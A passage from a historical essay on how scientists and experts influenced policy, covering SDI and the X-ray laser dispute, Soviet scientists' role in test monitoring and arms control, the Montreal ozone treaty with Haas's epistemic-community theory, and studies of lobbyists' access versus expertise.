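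The White House did very little technical review before the announcement. Its panel on military technology heard about the X-ray laser from Livermore scientists in June 1982 and again on 17 February 1983. Between those briefings, the laboratory's estimate of when the laser would be bright enough slipped by a few years, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The briefings covered a single device, but a national shield would also need sensors, computers and a way to survive attack. McFarlane showed the speech to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 19 March, four days before Reagan gave it. According to SpaceNews, McFarlane wanted Keyworth's help in winning over scientists, especially Teller. Time reported that the White House did not consult the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was in turmoil over the nomination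 of a new director.

*They Called It Star Wars* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) describes the passage on missile defence as a short insert at the end of an otherwise routine speech about the defence programme. In it, Reagan asked the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was the research programme that followed. A White House science consultant later told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that nobody in the administration "had thought through the consequences". The consultant was anonymous, but the dates support the remark.

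Keyworth firmly denied that Teller was behind the decision. In *George Keyworth* (Rhodes, 1983), an interview held four months after the speech, he said he had arranged Teller's appointment himself and that Teller had come mainly to discuss the nuclear freeze movement. He remembered Reagan complaining in the summer of 1981 that nations should be able to find something better than two men facing each other with cocked pistols. In his account, Reagan asked people he trusted whether reasonable technical options existed, and did not ask how they worked. The journalist Robert Scheer disagreed. He argued in *The Whistle Blower*, in reply to a letter from Hall, a retired missile engineer, that Reagan's hope depended on a breakthrough and that all the available evidence pointed to Teller's laser.

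Keyworth was defending a president he still served, but Reagan's diary mostly supports him. The February entry mentions neither Teller nor lasers. Reagan also had a political reason to act. About a million people had rallied in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote in an account reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the speech provided "a potent argument" against the freeze movement. Teller probably made Reagan more confident that physicists could deliver a defence, but Reagan had wanted one before they met.

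### The dispute at Livermore

Teller continued to promote the laser. On 22 December 1983, after an underground test, he wrote to Keyworth that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design work, thought this was premature. He drafted a letter saying that many questions of physics remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't send it.

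A year later Teller wrote to McFarlane, by then national security adviser, and to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles rose into its view. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory, and Livermore had not tested it in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff wrote another correction, calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". He estimated that reaching even the original Excalibur's brightness would require about $150 million a year for several years, and a complete weapon several billion dollars more. Batzel again preferred that the letter stay in the laboratory.

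Batzel told the GAO's auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not be misled. That was a reasonable defence of the first letter, but McFarlane, a former Marine officer, was less likely to spot the optimism. Woodruff saw Keyworth briefly and spent two hours going through Teller's claims with Nitze. He never had a chance to put his view to McFarlane or to William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's protégé Lowell Wood briefed in April 1985. Woodruff resigned his post that October. In a grievance that became public in the Los Angeles Times (1987), he accused Teller and Wood of giving "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" accounts to the country's leaders.

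The GAO's auditors, however, found that Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984 Woodruff himself had written that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though he added that the laser's feasibility as a weapon remained unknown. The auditors also found no general agreement among the laboratory's scientists about Teller's accuracy. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, which takes Woodruff's side, claims that five of the eight scientists interviewed said the auditors had misrepresented them. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that the GAO refused a congressman's demand for a retraction. Woodruff was nevertheless right about the weapon. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the executive desk, and George Miller, who held Woodruff's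 old post in 1988, said the laser was still not ready for engineering.

Some of Reagan's staff already discounted what Teller told them. In November 1983 Ty Cobb, a member of the National Security Council staff, wrote of Teller's "obsession with X-ray lasers" (Cobb (1983), in *Teller-Poindexter Meeting*). Before Teller saw Reagan again in June 1985, Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" for Excalibur. Keyworth wrote that Excalibur would be a powerful first-strike weapon if it worked, and that officials had kept it out of SDI's "limelight" for that reason and because it was nuclear. History News Network's *Rethinking Reagan* (2011) cites this memorandum as evidence that SDI was a cover for Excalibur. Keyworth's words fit better with a simpler explanation, that Teller had helped to encourage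 a programme whose managers did not want his device at its centre.

In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a much more thorough assessment. Its study group, which had access to secret data on lasers and particle beams, concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Scientists had yet to confirm many of the basic physical ideas behind the X-ray laser. The group did not study rockets that destroy missiles by hitting them, which SDI also funded. But its findings contrast sharply with Keyworth's opinion in 1983 that most of the scientific obstacles had shrunk drastically. The United States never deployed an X-ray laser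 or a national shield, and the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993.

### The case for cheap countermeasures

Time reported that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called Reagan's plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". His government then had to decide whether to build a similar system. It consulted, among others, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who had developed high-powered lasers. He had already taken part in official reviews of Soviet proposals for space-based defence, which had highlighted the systems' weaknesses.

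Much of what follows comes from an account that three participants published in July 2026. Frank von Hippel chaired the Federation of American Scientists, Roald Sagdeev directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, and Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They write that after Reagan's speech, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists to study the arms race and talk to American scientists, with Sagdeev as his deputy. Sagdeev led several studies that advised against copying SDI and recommended countermeasures that would cost much less than the American defence.

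The reasoning was close to Garwin and Bethe's in 1968. A satellite follows a predictable path and has nothing to hide behind. Keyworth admitted in 1983 that a large laser in orbit might need more energy to defend itself than an enemy would need to attack it, so he preferred lasers on the ground with mirrors in space. An attacker could also release decoys, or build rockets that burned out while still inside the atmosphere, where the air would absorb X-rays. The Soviet Union could wait to see what the Americans built before paying for any of these countermeasures.

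Velikhov's committee also wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, answered in April 1983 that they wanted the 1972 treaty "strengthened rather than weakened". The exchange led to a series of visits, so Velikhov had already heard the American technical criticism of missile defence first hand when the Communist Party's Central Committee invited him to join Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984. After Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov was one of his close advisers.

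Gorbachev seems to have accepted only part of the advice. At his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he said that a shield would never be perfect and that Soviet missiles would get through. But he refused to eliminate ballistic missiles unless Reagan confined SDI research to the laboratory, a strange condition if cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield. The Soviet Union also kept working on space weapons, and in May 1987 it launched a large test platform for an orbiting laser, which failed to reach orbit. That December Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had accepted no new limits on SDI. The scientists' argument may have made that easier, but any such effect took more than two years, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement.

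### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet underground nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant the moratorium to last until the end of the year, then extended it through 1986. Reagan did not join. The usual American objection was that nobody could verify a ban on small underground tests, because their tremors resemble those of earthquakes.

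At a Copenhagen conference that October marking the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions, with private money and without asking permission. Von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. Separately, Cochran worked out a plan for monitoring stations around both countries' test sites and presented it at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov consulted colleagues and obtained government approval over a weekend, then signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the chair of Cochran's organisation.

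The Americans arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site with Soviet seismologists. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to reduce surface noise. They chose seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers usually studied, because these frequencies could reveal a small nuclear test even when earthquake waves were also present. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, waves from a distant earthquake were prominent in the usual band, but a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan stood out clearly in a higher band about a minute later. The scientists also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves.

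The stations had their greatest political effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, had worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey. Supporters then needed six years to find enough votes in the Senate. By that time the Soviet Union had collapsed, which weakened the case for testing more than seismic data could. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, and the negotiations it required produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has not ratified.

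Von Hippel and colleagues had a stake in this story, but independent research supports their main claim. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Von Hippel and colleagues' account is most convincing on the stations. Khrushchev had haggled over three inspections a year, but in 1986 a Soviet physicist with an official position took only a few days to get permission for foreigners to live and work near a secret test site.

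### The warhead on the *Slava*

Velikhov next used openness to answer American accusations. In 1987 he arranged for three members of Congress to visit a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington called a breach of the 1972 treaty. The visitors judged that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing interceptors. But the treaty still prohibited a radar of that kind in that location, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later. In 1989 Velikhov took an American group to a laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, which a Pentagon publication had described as part of a Soviet counterpart to SDI. They found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had failed to detect a reflection even from a satellite carrying a special reflector.

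The visit to Sary Shagan followed an experiment at sea. American ships carried cruise missiles that could reach Moscow from European waters, some with nuclear warheads and some without. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit the nuclear ones, but American negotiators said that nobody could tell the two kinds apart without intrusive inspection. Sagdeev wanted to know how far away a radiation detector could recognise a warhead. With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the *Slava*, a missile cruiser and the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for one day, 5 July 1989.

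The crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into one of the launchers. Warhead plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. A Soviet detector on the side of a helicopter detected those neutrons from up to 70 metres away. On deck, Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter measured the warhead's gamma rays with an American instrument, while Soviet scientists used their own.

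The experiment disproved the claim that only intrusive inspection could reveal a warhead on a ship. But 70 metres is very close to a warship, and a navy could shield a warhead with neutron-absorbing material. The result did not lead to a treaty using such detectors. In September 1991 President Bush ordered nuclear cruise missiles off American surface ships and attack submarines on his own initiative, and Gorbachev responded with similar withdrawals.

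### Neff's uranium deal

By then the Soviet economy was collapsing, and the main danger had become that unpaid workers might sell nuclear material. From 1990 to 1993 Cochran, Paine, von Hippel and Sergei Kortunov, a young official in the Soviet foreign ministry, organised workshops where weapons scientists discussed how to dispose of surplus warheads. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, attended one in Washington in October 1991, where he approached Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister responsible for Soviet atomic energy.

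Neff suggested that the Soviet Union dilute its surplus weapons uranium and sell it as fuel for power stations. Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and most reactors need less than 5 per cent. Oppenheimer had proposed the same dilution, called denaturing, in 1946. Under Neff's scheme, American reactors would burn the fuel, so the risk of a government enriching it again mattered much less.

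Mikhailov liked the idea, and on 24 October Neff published it in *The New York Times*. Von Hippel and colleagues credit Senator Pete Domenici and two physicists in the Clinton administration, Ernest Moniz and James Timbie, with supporting it. But the governments had already agreed on an outline in August 1992, under Bush, and they signed the agreement in February 1993. Over the next twenty years Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads. The resulting fuel met about half the needs of American nuclear power stations and earned Russia roughly $17 billion.

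Russia needed money and the United States wanted the uranium out of reach, so the governments might have thought of the sale without Neff. But he brought a specific plan to Mikhailov, the right official, within months of the failed coup of August 1991, and he knew the market well enough to make the plan credible. Neff had no long record of advising Mikhailov. But Mikhailov's ministry stood to earn money from the sale, so he had to trust Neff only enough to consider the plan.

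### Open and centralised states

Political scientists have tried to explain why similar groups of experts had much more influence in Moscow than in Washington. In 1994, Thomas Risse-Kappen attributed the difference to how each country made decisions. In a centralised state, few people can influence the leader, so new ideas may have no effect for decades. But if the leader accepts one, nobody else can easily stop it. In an open state, experts can promote a proposal through Congress, the press, the agencies and the White House, but opponents also have many chances to block it, so its supporters need a broad coalition.

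The history of nuclear testing fits this argument well. Once Velikhov had Gorbachev's confidence, he could obtain a test site over a weekend and a warship for a day. His American partners reached Congress easily but needed six years to turn a House vote into law. Unlike a Soviet scientist, though, they could keep working through Congress after the president had refused.

SDI fits less neatly, because it shows that one convinced leader can start a programme in an open state, though he needs others to keep it going. Reagan committed the United States to SDI in a speech, with very little consultation and no coalition, much as a Soviet leader might have done. But he needed Congress to fund it. After Teller's visit in June 1985, he complained in his diary that Congress was cutting the research money at a critical moment.

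In a centralised system, experts' influence also depends on who the leader is. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel traces much of Gorbachev's foreign policy to scholars at a Moscow research institute, whose ideas had existed in some form since the 1960s without reaching the leadership. The scholars got their opportunity when a foreign policy crisis coincided with a receptive leader. In *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires*, Checkel (1999) also includes shifts in international power among the causes of change, and argues that individuals played an important part because of the Soviet Union's authoritarian legacy.

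Other scholars think the experts get too much credit. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that researchers have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few sketchy accounts of the economic pressure. They argue that the declining Soviet economy could no longer support a worldwide rivalry. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev and his allies adopted strategic concepts that served their domestic programme, since they wanted lower military spending and calmer foreign relations, and that the armed forces had lost much of their political power.

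Economic weakness helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to hear that he need not copy SDI. Sagdeev's advice would save money, and a leader with a growing economy might have ignored it. The economy explains less well why he let American seismologists into a secret site in Kazakhstan, which saved very little and went against a Soviet fear of foreign inspectors that dated back to Stalin. The scientists probably influenced the form of his policy more than his decision to seek better relations.

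Evangelista found that after 1989 outside experts had more freedom to promote their policies in Moscow but less success in getting the government to carry them out, because power had become more dispersed. Neff's deal is an exception, probably because it paid the ministry that had to implement it. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, found a similar pattern in the wider nuclear cooperation of the 1990s. The thesis reports that contacts from before the Soviet collapse helped to launch joint programmes between weapons laboratories, but the scientists' influence faded as Russian researchers lost their resources and bureaucratic interests divided them.

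## The ozone treaty and the theory of expert communities, 1974 to 1994

Political scientists also looked for expert influence outside weapons policy, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer became one of their main examples. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. At the time, no one had proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

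Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause cancer. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, many miles up. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of rocket exhaust, suggested that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a large source of chlorine. CFCs do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

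### The spray-can ban

Rowland and other scientists took the warning to the press and to Congress. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, asked for two or three years to do more research and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how consumers moved faster than the government. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other large companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and federal agencies moved to phase out nonessential ones. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not have to prove damage first.

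Public pressure ended once CFC spray cans disappeared. In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict other uses of CFCs. But the National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted an ozone loss of 16 per cent, soon lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The new Reagan administration was unsympathetic to further regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

### How the American position formed

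In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues in the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Around the same time, an American-led group of about 150 scientists from several countries completed a three-volume assessment of the stratosphere. It gave governments a common body of data, which the seismologists at Geneva in 1959 had failed to produce.

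The EPA's new administrator, Lee Thomas, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere, and his officials argued that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits an earlier petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the agency to draw up a plan for the ozone layer. Miller advised Morris on the paper, so he had some say in how it describes his role.

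Richard Benedick, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, became chief negotiator in 1985. The department set out its principles for a treaty in November 1986, and talks began the following month. The most detailed account by a participant is Benedick's testimony to the Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). He recalls that late in the negotiations some officials in the administration tried to reverse the American position and have him dismissed. They argued that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

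Benedick does not mention any scientist who argued the case to Reagan in private. In his account, scientists influenced the president indirectly, through officials who had adopted their conclusions and through a public row that made the opposing view look foolish. Congress also applied pressure. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing in May 1987 whether his bills on the subject had helped the negotiators, Benedick said they had.

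### The negotiation

The twelve countries of the European Community were the main opponents of deep cuts. Company executives sat on some of their delegations, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Most other governments were indifferent. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem".

Experts helped negotiators compare specific proposals. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme, which ran the talks, held a scientific meeting to compare what different models predicted under various control strategies. Officials also had to define what a country was promising to limit. The American position paper defined a country's CFC consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and any amount it destroyed, so a country could not avoid the limit by buying CFCs abroad.

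Some of the movement towards agreement had little to do with science. The past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers drafted its position, and once Britain was no longer among them, the group could support stricter controls. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN programme, became a forceful mediator after the chair of one deadlocked meeting suddenly had to leave, according to a British account that Parson (1997) summarises in *International Environmental Negotiations*. According to the same account, supporters of controls could open with extreme demands and still gain something when they retreated, while opponents could offer nothing weaker than the status quo.

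The final text required a 50 per cent cut in production by the end of the century. The Senate ratified it unanimously.

### Haas's theory

Peter Haas made the ozone treaty a central case in his theory of epistemic communities. In his 1992 definition, the experts in such a community share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how policy could change it
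- notions of validity, meaning agreed tests for weighing evidence
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off

The combination of shared values, causal beliefs and tests of evidence distinguishes an epistemic community from other groups that advise governments. Economists as a profession share methods but not values, though Haas thinks a school such as the Keynesians might qualify. Campaigners do not qualify because they have no agreed tests of evidence, even though they share values. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

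Haas describes the process in three steps. First, often after a shock, leaders face uncertainty and may not know what course would serve their own interests. They then turn to specialists, who offer an interpretation of what causes the problem and what each response would lead to, and leaders use it to work out their aims. Finally, in a step Haas calls institutionalisation, the specialists gain places in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view can outlast the crisis. Haas is explaining the experts' influence and does not claim that they are right. He also accepts that they may agree and still produce no cooperation. In talks on commodity prices, new research showed that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

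The theory would gain support if officials accepted the scientists' explanation before choosing a policy, and if the experts' influence outlasted public alarm. It would lose support if the experts disagreed on the central points when governments decided, or if each government simply followed its own industry's interests.

Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected the timing and strictness of the controls. He says they did this mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for everyone else.

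The evidence for the last of Haas's steps is strong. The treaty set up independent panels to review the science and the available technology, and governments used the panels' findings to revise the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that expert communities keep their influence mainly through institutions they helped create, and the ozone panels fit that description well.

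The earlier steps are harder to establish. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the community's membership according to Haas, includes Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, Stolarski and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior, John Negroponte. If the officials who shaped the American position count as members, then the community influenced that position partly by definition. To avoid this circular argument, Haas would have to show that the officials took their beliefs from the scientists. Benedick's testimony supports this, but he had a strong motive to present his policy as the scientific one.

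Britain is a difficult case for the theory. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet their government opposed strong controls. Benedick says it even stopped financing the Antarctic research, and that American chemical manufacturers paid instead because they wanted the question settled. Haas could reply that the British scientists lacked the allies in government that their American colleagues had. But Britain also had a large CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, which still sold CFCs for aerosols, so commercial interests would also explain the government's opposition.

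### Litfin's knowledge brokers

The political scientist Karen Litfin tested Haas's theory on the ozone case and concluded that the evidence did not support it. According to Parson, who reviewed her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she found that scientists had not fully agreed, and that the same findings could be interpreted in several ways that suited different governments. She gave much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", fairly low-ranking officials with technical skills who interpreted the science for negotiators.

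The science available in 1987 supports her. Benedick concedes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. The strongest confirmation of ozone loss came in March 1988, six months after the signing, when an international panel reported a decline over the northern hemisphere. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its cause, though Benedick thinks it put the role of CFCs beyond dispute.

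Litfin notes that in 1986 officials began to emphasise what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. In one set of projections that Haas cites, health effects were 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. The growth rate was a forecast about markets, so atmospheric chemists could not settle it. DuPont's scientists also changed their advice after they ran the models with rising production and found significant ozone losses in almost every case.

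After 1987 negotiators increasingly compared policies by "chlorine loading", the amount of chlorine that each would leave in the stratosphere. Scientists agreed more about this quantity than about the ozone loss it would cause. The natural chlorine concentration was 0.6 parts per billion, and the Antarctic hole had appeared only after levels passed about 2. By 1988 they had reached 3 and were still rising. A policy that held them steady would make the hole permanent, so negotiators had a clear technical reason to go beyond the cuts they had just agreed.

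Chlorine loading is a good example of problem-specific knowledge, and the brokers who used it needed the trust of the negotiators they briefed, not a president's confidence. Litfin's account may be closer to Haas's than she suggests, because Haas also expects experts to work through government posts and to supply interpretations. They disagree mainly about how much scientific consensus mattered. Litfin's position is the stronger one for 1987, but a broker could not have made the case without a credible theory and a common set of measurements. Parson also notes that Litfin's method does not let her test other explanations, including commercial ones.

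### DuPont's interests

The American spray-can ban left DuPont with spare capacity and low prices, while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. Grundmann argues that American producers therefore wanted a treaty to impose similar restrictions on their European rivals.

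DuPont also had a longer-term reason to accept controls. By the late 1970s it had identified several possible substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Few companies had the skill to make the substitutes, so profits would probably be higher. But customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that studies of environmental treaties give too little weight to companies' power over technology and too much to governments' role in forcing companies to innovate.

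These interests explain why DuPont could accept a treaty, but not why it waited until September 1986. It already had spare capacity and possible substitutes in 1980, when it organised opposition to the EPA's proposal and then let its research lapse. By 1986 the ozone hole had revived public concern, the company's scientists had changed their assessment, and its managers expected strict American regulation if they did nothing. They preferred a treaty that bound their competitors too. Even then, DuPont said publicly that the science justified a limit on production but no immediate cut.

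The company did not get everything it wanted afterwards. Congress taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes it planned to sell, and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without buying its replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. Their evidence supports this better than an explanation based on corporate self-interest alone.

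A broader economic argument holds that the United States backed the treaty because it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so even expensive substitutes would add little to it. But the cuts were not especially easy for Americans, who had given up CFC sprays a decade earlier. European countries could make much of the reduction by doing the same, while American industry had to find savings in refrigeration, foam and electronics. Any estimate of the benefits also depended on how much ozone would disappear and how many cancers would result, figures that officials could get only from experts.

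### Distance from high politics

Haas includes a case that limits his own theory. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the American and British economic settlement after the Second World War. According to Haas, Ikenberry found that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

The ozone dispute was political enough to reach Reagan and the newspapers, but no government thought its survival depended on CFCs, and five companies in four countries dominated production. The ozone treaty required governments to regulate a few factories, while the 1946 plan would have required Stalin to admit foreigners to his uranium mines. Adler's application of the same theory to missile defence suggests that experts can sometimes influence security policy too, though the Soviet Union had its own military and economic reasons to sign the treaty limiting those defences.

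In 1987 Benedick recommended an international body to assess climate science, modelled on the ozone assessments, and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the following year. Grundmann observes that the panel put the problem on the political agenda, but that efforts to control warming have failed so far. He attributes the difference from ozone mainly to the economy's dependence on fossil fuels, which had no substitutes as cheap or convenient as those for CFCs. He also stresses that scientists still disagree about how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. That uncertainty probably matters less than the cost of replacing fossil fuels, because governments signed the ozone treaty in Montreal while forecasts of ozone loss were also changing with each new model.

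## Measuring what access and knowledge each contribute, 2012 to 2025

In the ozone negotiations, the officials who understood the science also had the negotiators' confidence, so nobody can tell how much each advantage contributed. The weapons cases have the same problem. Governments give access to people they think are knowledgeable, and people with access then learn which questions the government needs answered. James Killian's panels could contradict Strauss about nuclear testing partly because the White House let them see the secret data, and historians have no comparable case to show what the panels would have achieved from outside.

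Researchers can better separate the effects of access and knowledge when they study decisions that governments make often. They can study events that remove someone's access but not their knowledge, or they can randomly assign access or information. Economists and political scientists have used both methods, mostly to study American lobbying and local government.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

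Many Washington lobbyists once worked for the federal government. They tend to say that clients hire them for their ability and experience, while critics say that clients pay for their contacts. When a senator retires or loses an election, a former aide who now lobbies loses a contact in office but still knows as much about tax law. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen used such departures in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2010, final version 2012) to separate the value of contacts from the value of knowledge. They matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked in Congress, and found 88 lobbyists whose former senator left during those years and 145 whose former representative did. They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure, using former aides from the same party and chamber to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

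When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. Revenue here means the total value of the contracts a lobbyist worked on, not salary. It had not been declining beforehand, but it fell in the first half-year after the senator left and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The loss was 36 per cent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent for the Appropriations Committee, both of which deal with the budget. Lobbyists whose former employers had sat on neither committee had no measurable loss. When a representative left, the average loss was small and could have been due to chance, but former aides to members of the House's tax-writing committee lost 35 per cent.

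This is strong evidence that clients pay for access to powerful people. It is weaker evidence about influence, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues observed what clients paid and not what they got in return. It also does not fully separate access from knowledge. A former aide knows how the senator thinks and which arguments the senator will accept, and that knowledge loses its value, as the friendship does, when the senator leaves office. The remaining 76 per cent of revenue cannot all be attributed to expertise either, because former aides usually know other people in Congress.

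Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, asked whether lobbyists stick to a subject or to a politician. They studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue in every active year. When members of Congress moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new committees' subjects, so a health lobbyist might begin working on defence. A lobbyist and a politician who changed committees had on average 0.16 new issues in common, and a connection raised that figure by 17 to 77 per cent, depending on the controls used. Lobbyists did not follow politicians of the other party, and specialists followed politicians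 less than other lobbyists did.

Politicians seem to use specialist lobbyists differently from non-specialists. Among the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17 per cent belonged to the other party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. Theories that treat lobbying as a source of information predict this, because a politician can learn more from two informed people with opposite biases than from one. A politician who only wanted to trade favours would have no obvious reason to seek out experts from the other party. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59 per cent.

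Clients paid more for both knowledge and access. A lobbying contract cost 3 to 5 per cent more if the team included a specialist in a relevant issue, and 8 to 10 per cent more if it included someone connected to a politician who worked on such an issue. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much each lobbyist added to the price, the specialists' premium disappeared, and lobbyists who worked on the narrowest range of issues earned less than others.

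These prices reflect scarcity as well as usefulness. If hundreds of lobbyists understand a subject and only five know the committee's chairman, clients will pay more for the five even when they need both access and knowledge. The measures are also rough. Campaign donations identified only about 40 per cent of the pairs in which a lobbyist had once worked for the politician. A "specialist" in this study is someone who concentrates on few subjects, with or without scientific training. Bertrand and colleagues note that large lobbying firms employ few people with technical backgrounds, even when they lobby on biotechnology or nuclear energy. The study therefore compares knowing politicians with knowing an issue's legislative history, which makes it poor evidence about the value of a physicist such as Oppenheimer.

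They also quote the Republican congressman John Boehner, who wrote in 2006 that many lobbyists were "complete mysteries" to the members they visited. He thought members could tell which lobbyists were honest only by knowing them personally for a long time. If he was right, connections also help politicians judge whether the knowledge they are offered is any good.

### Getting the meeting

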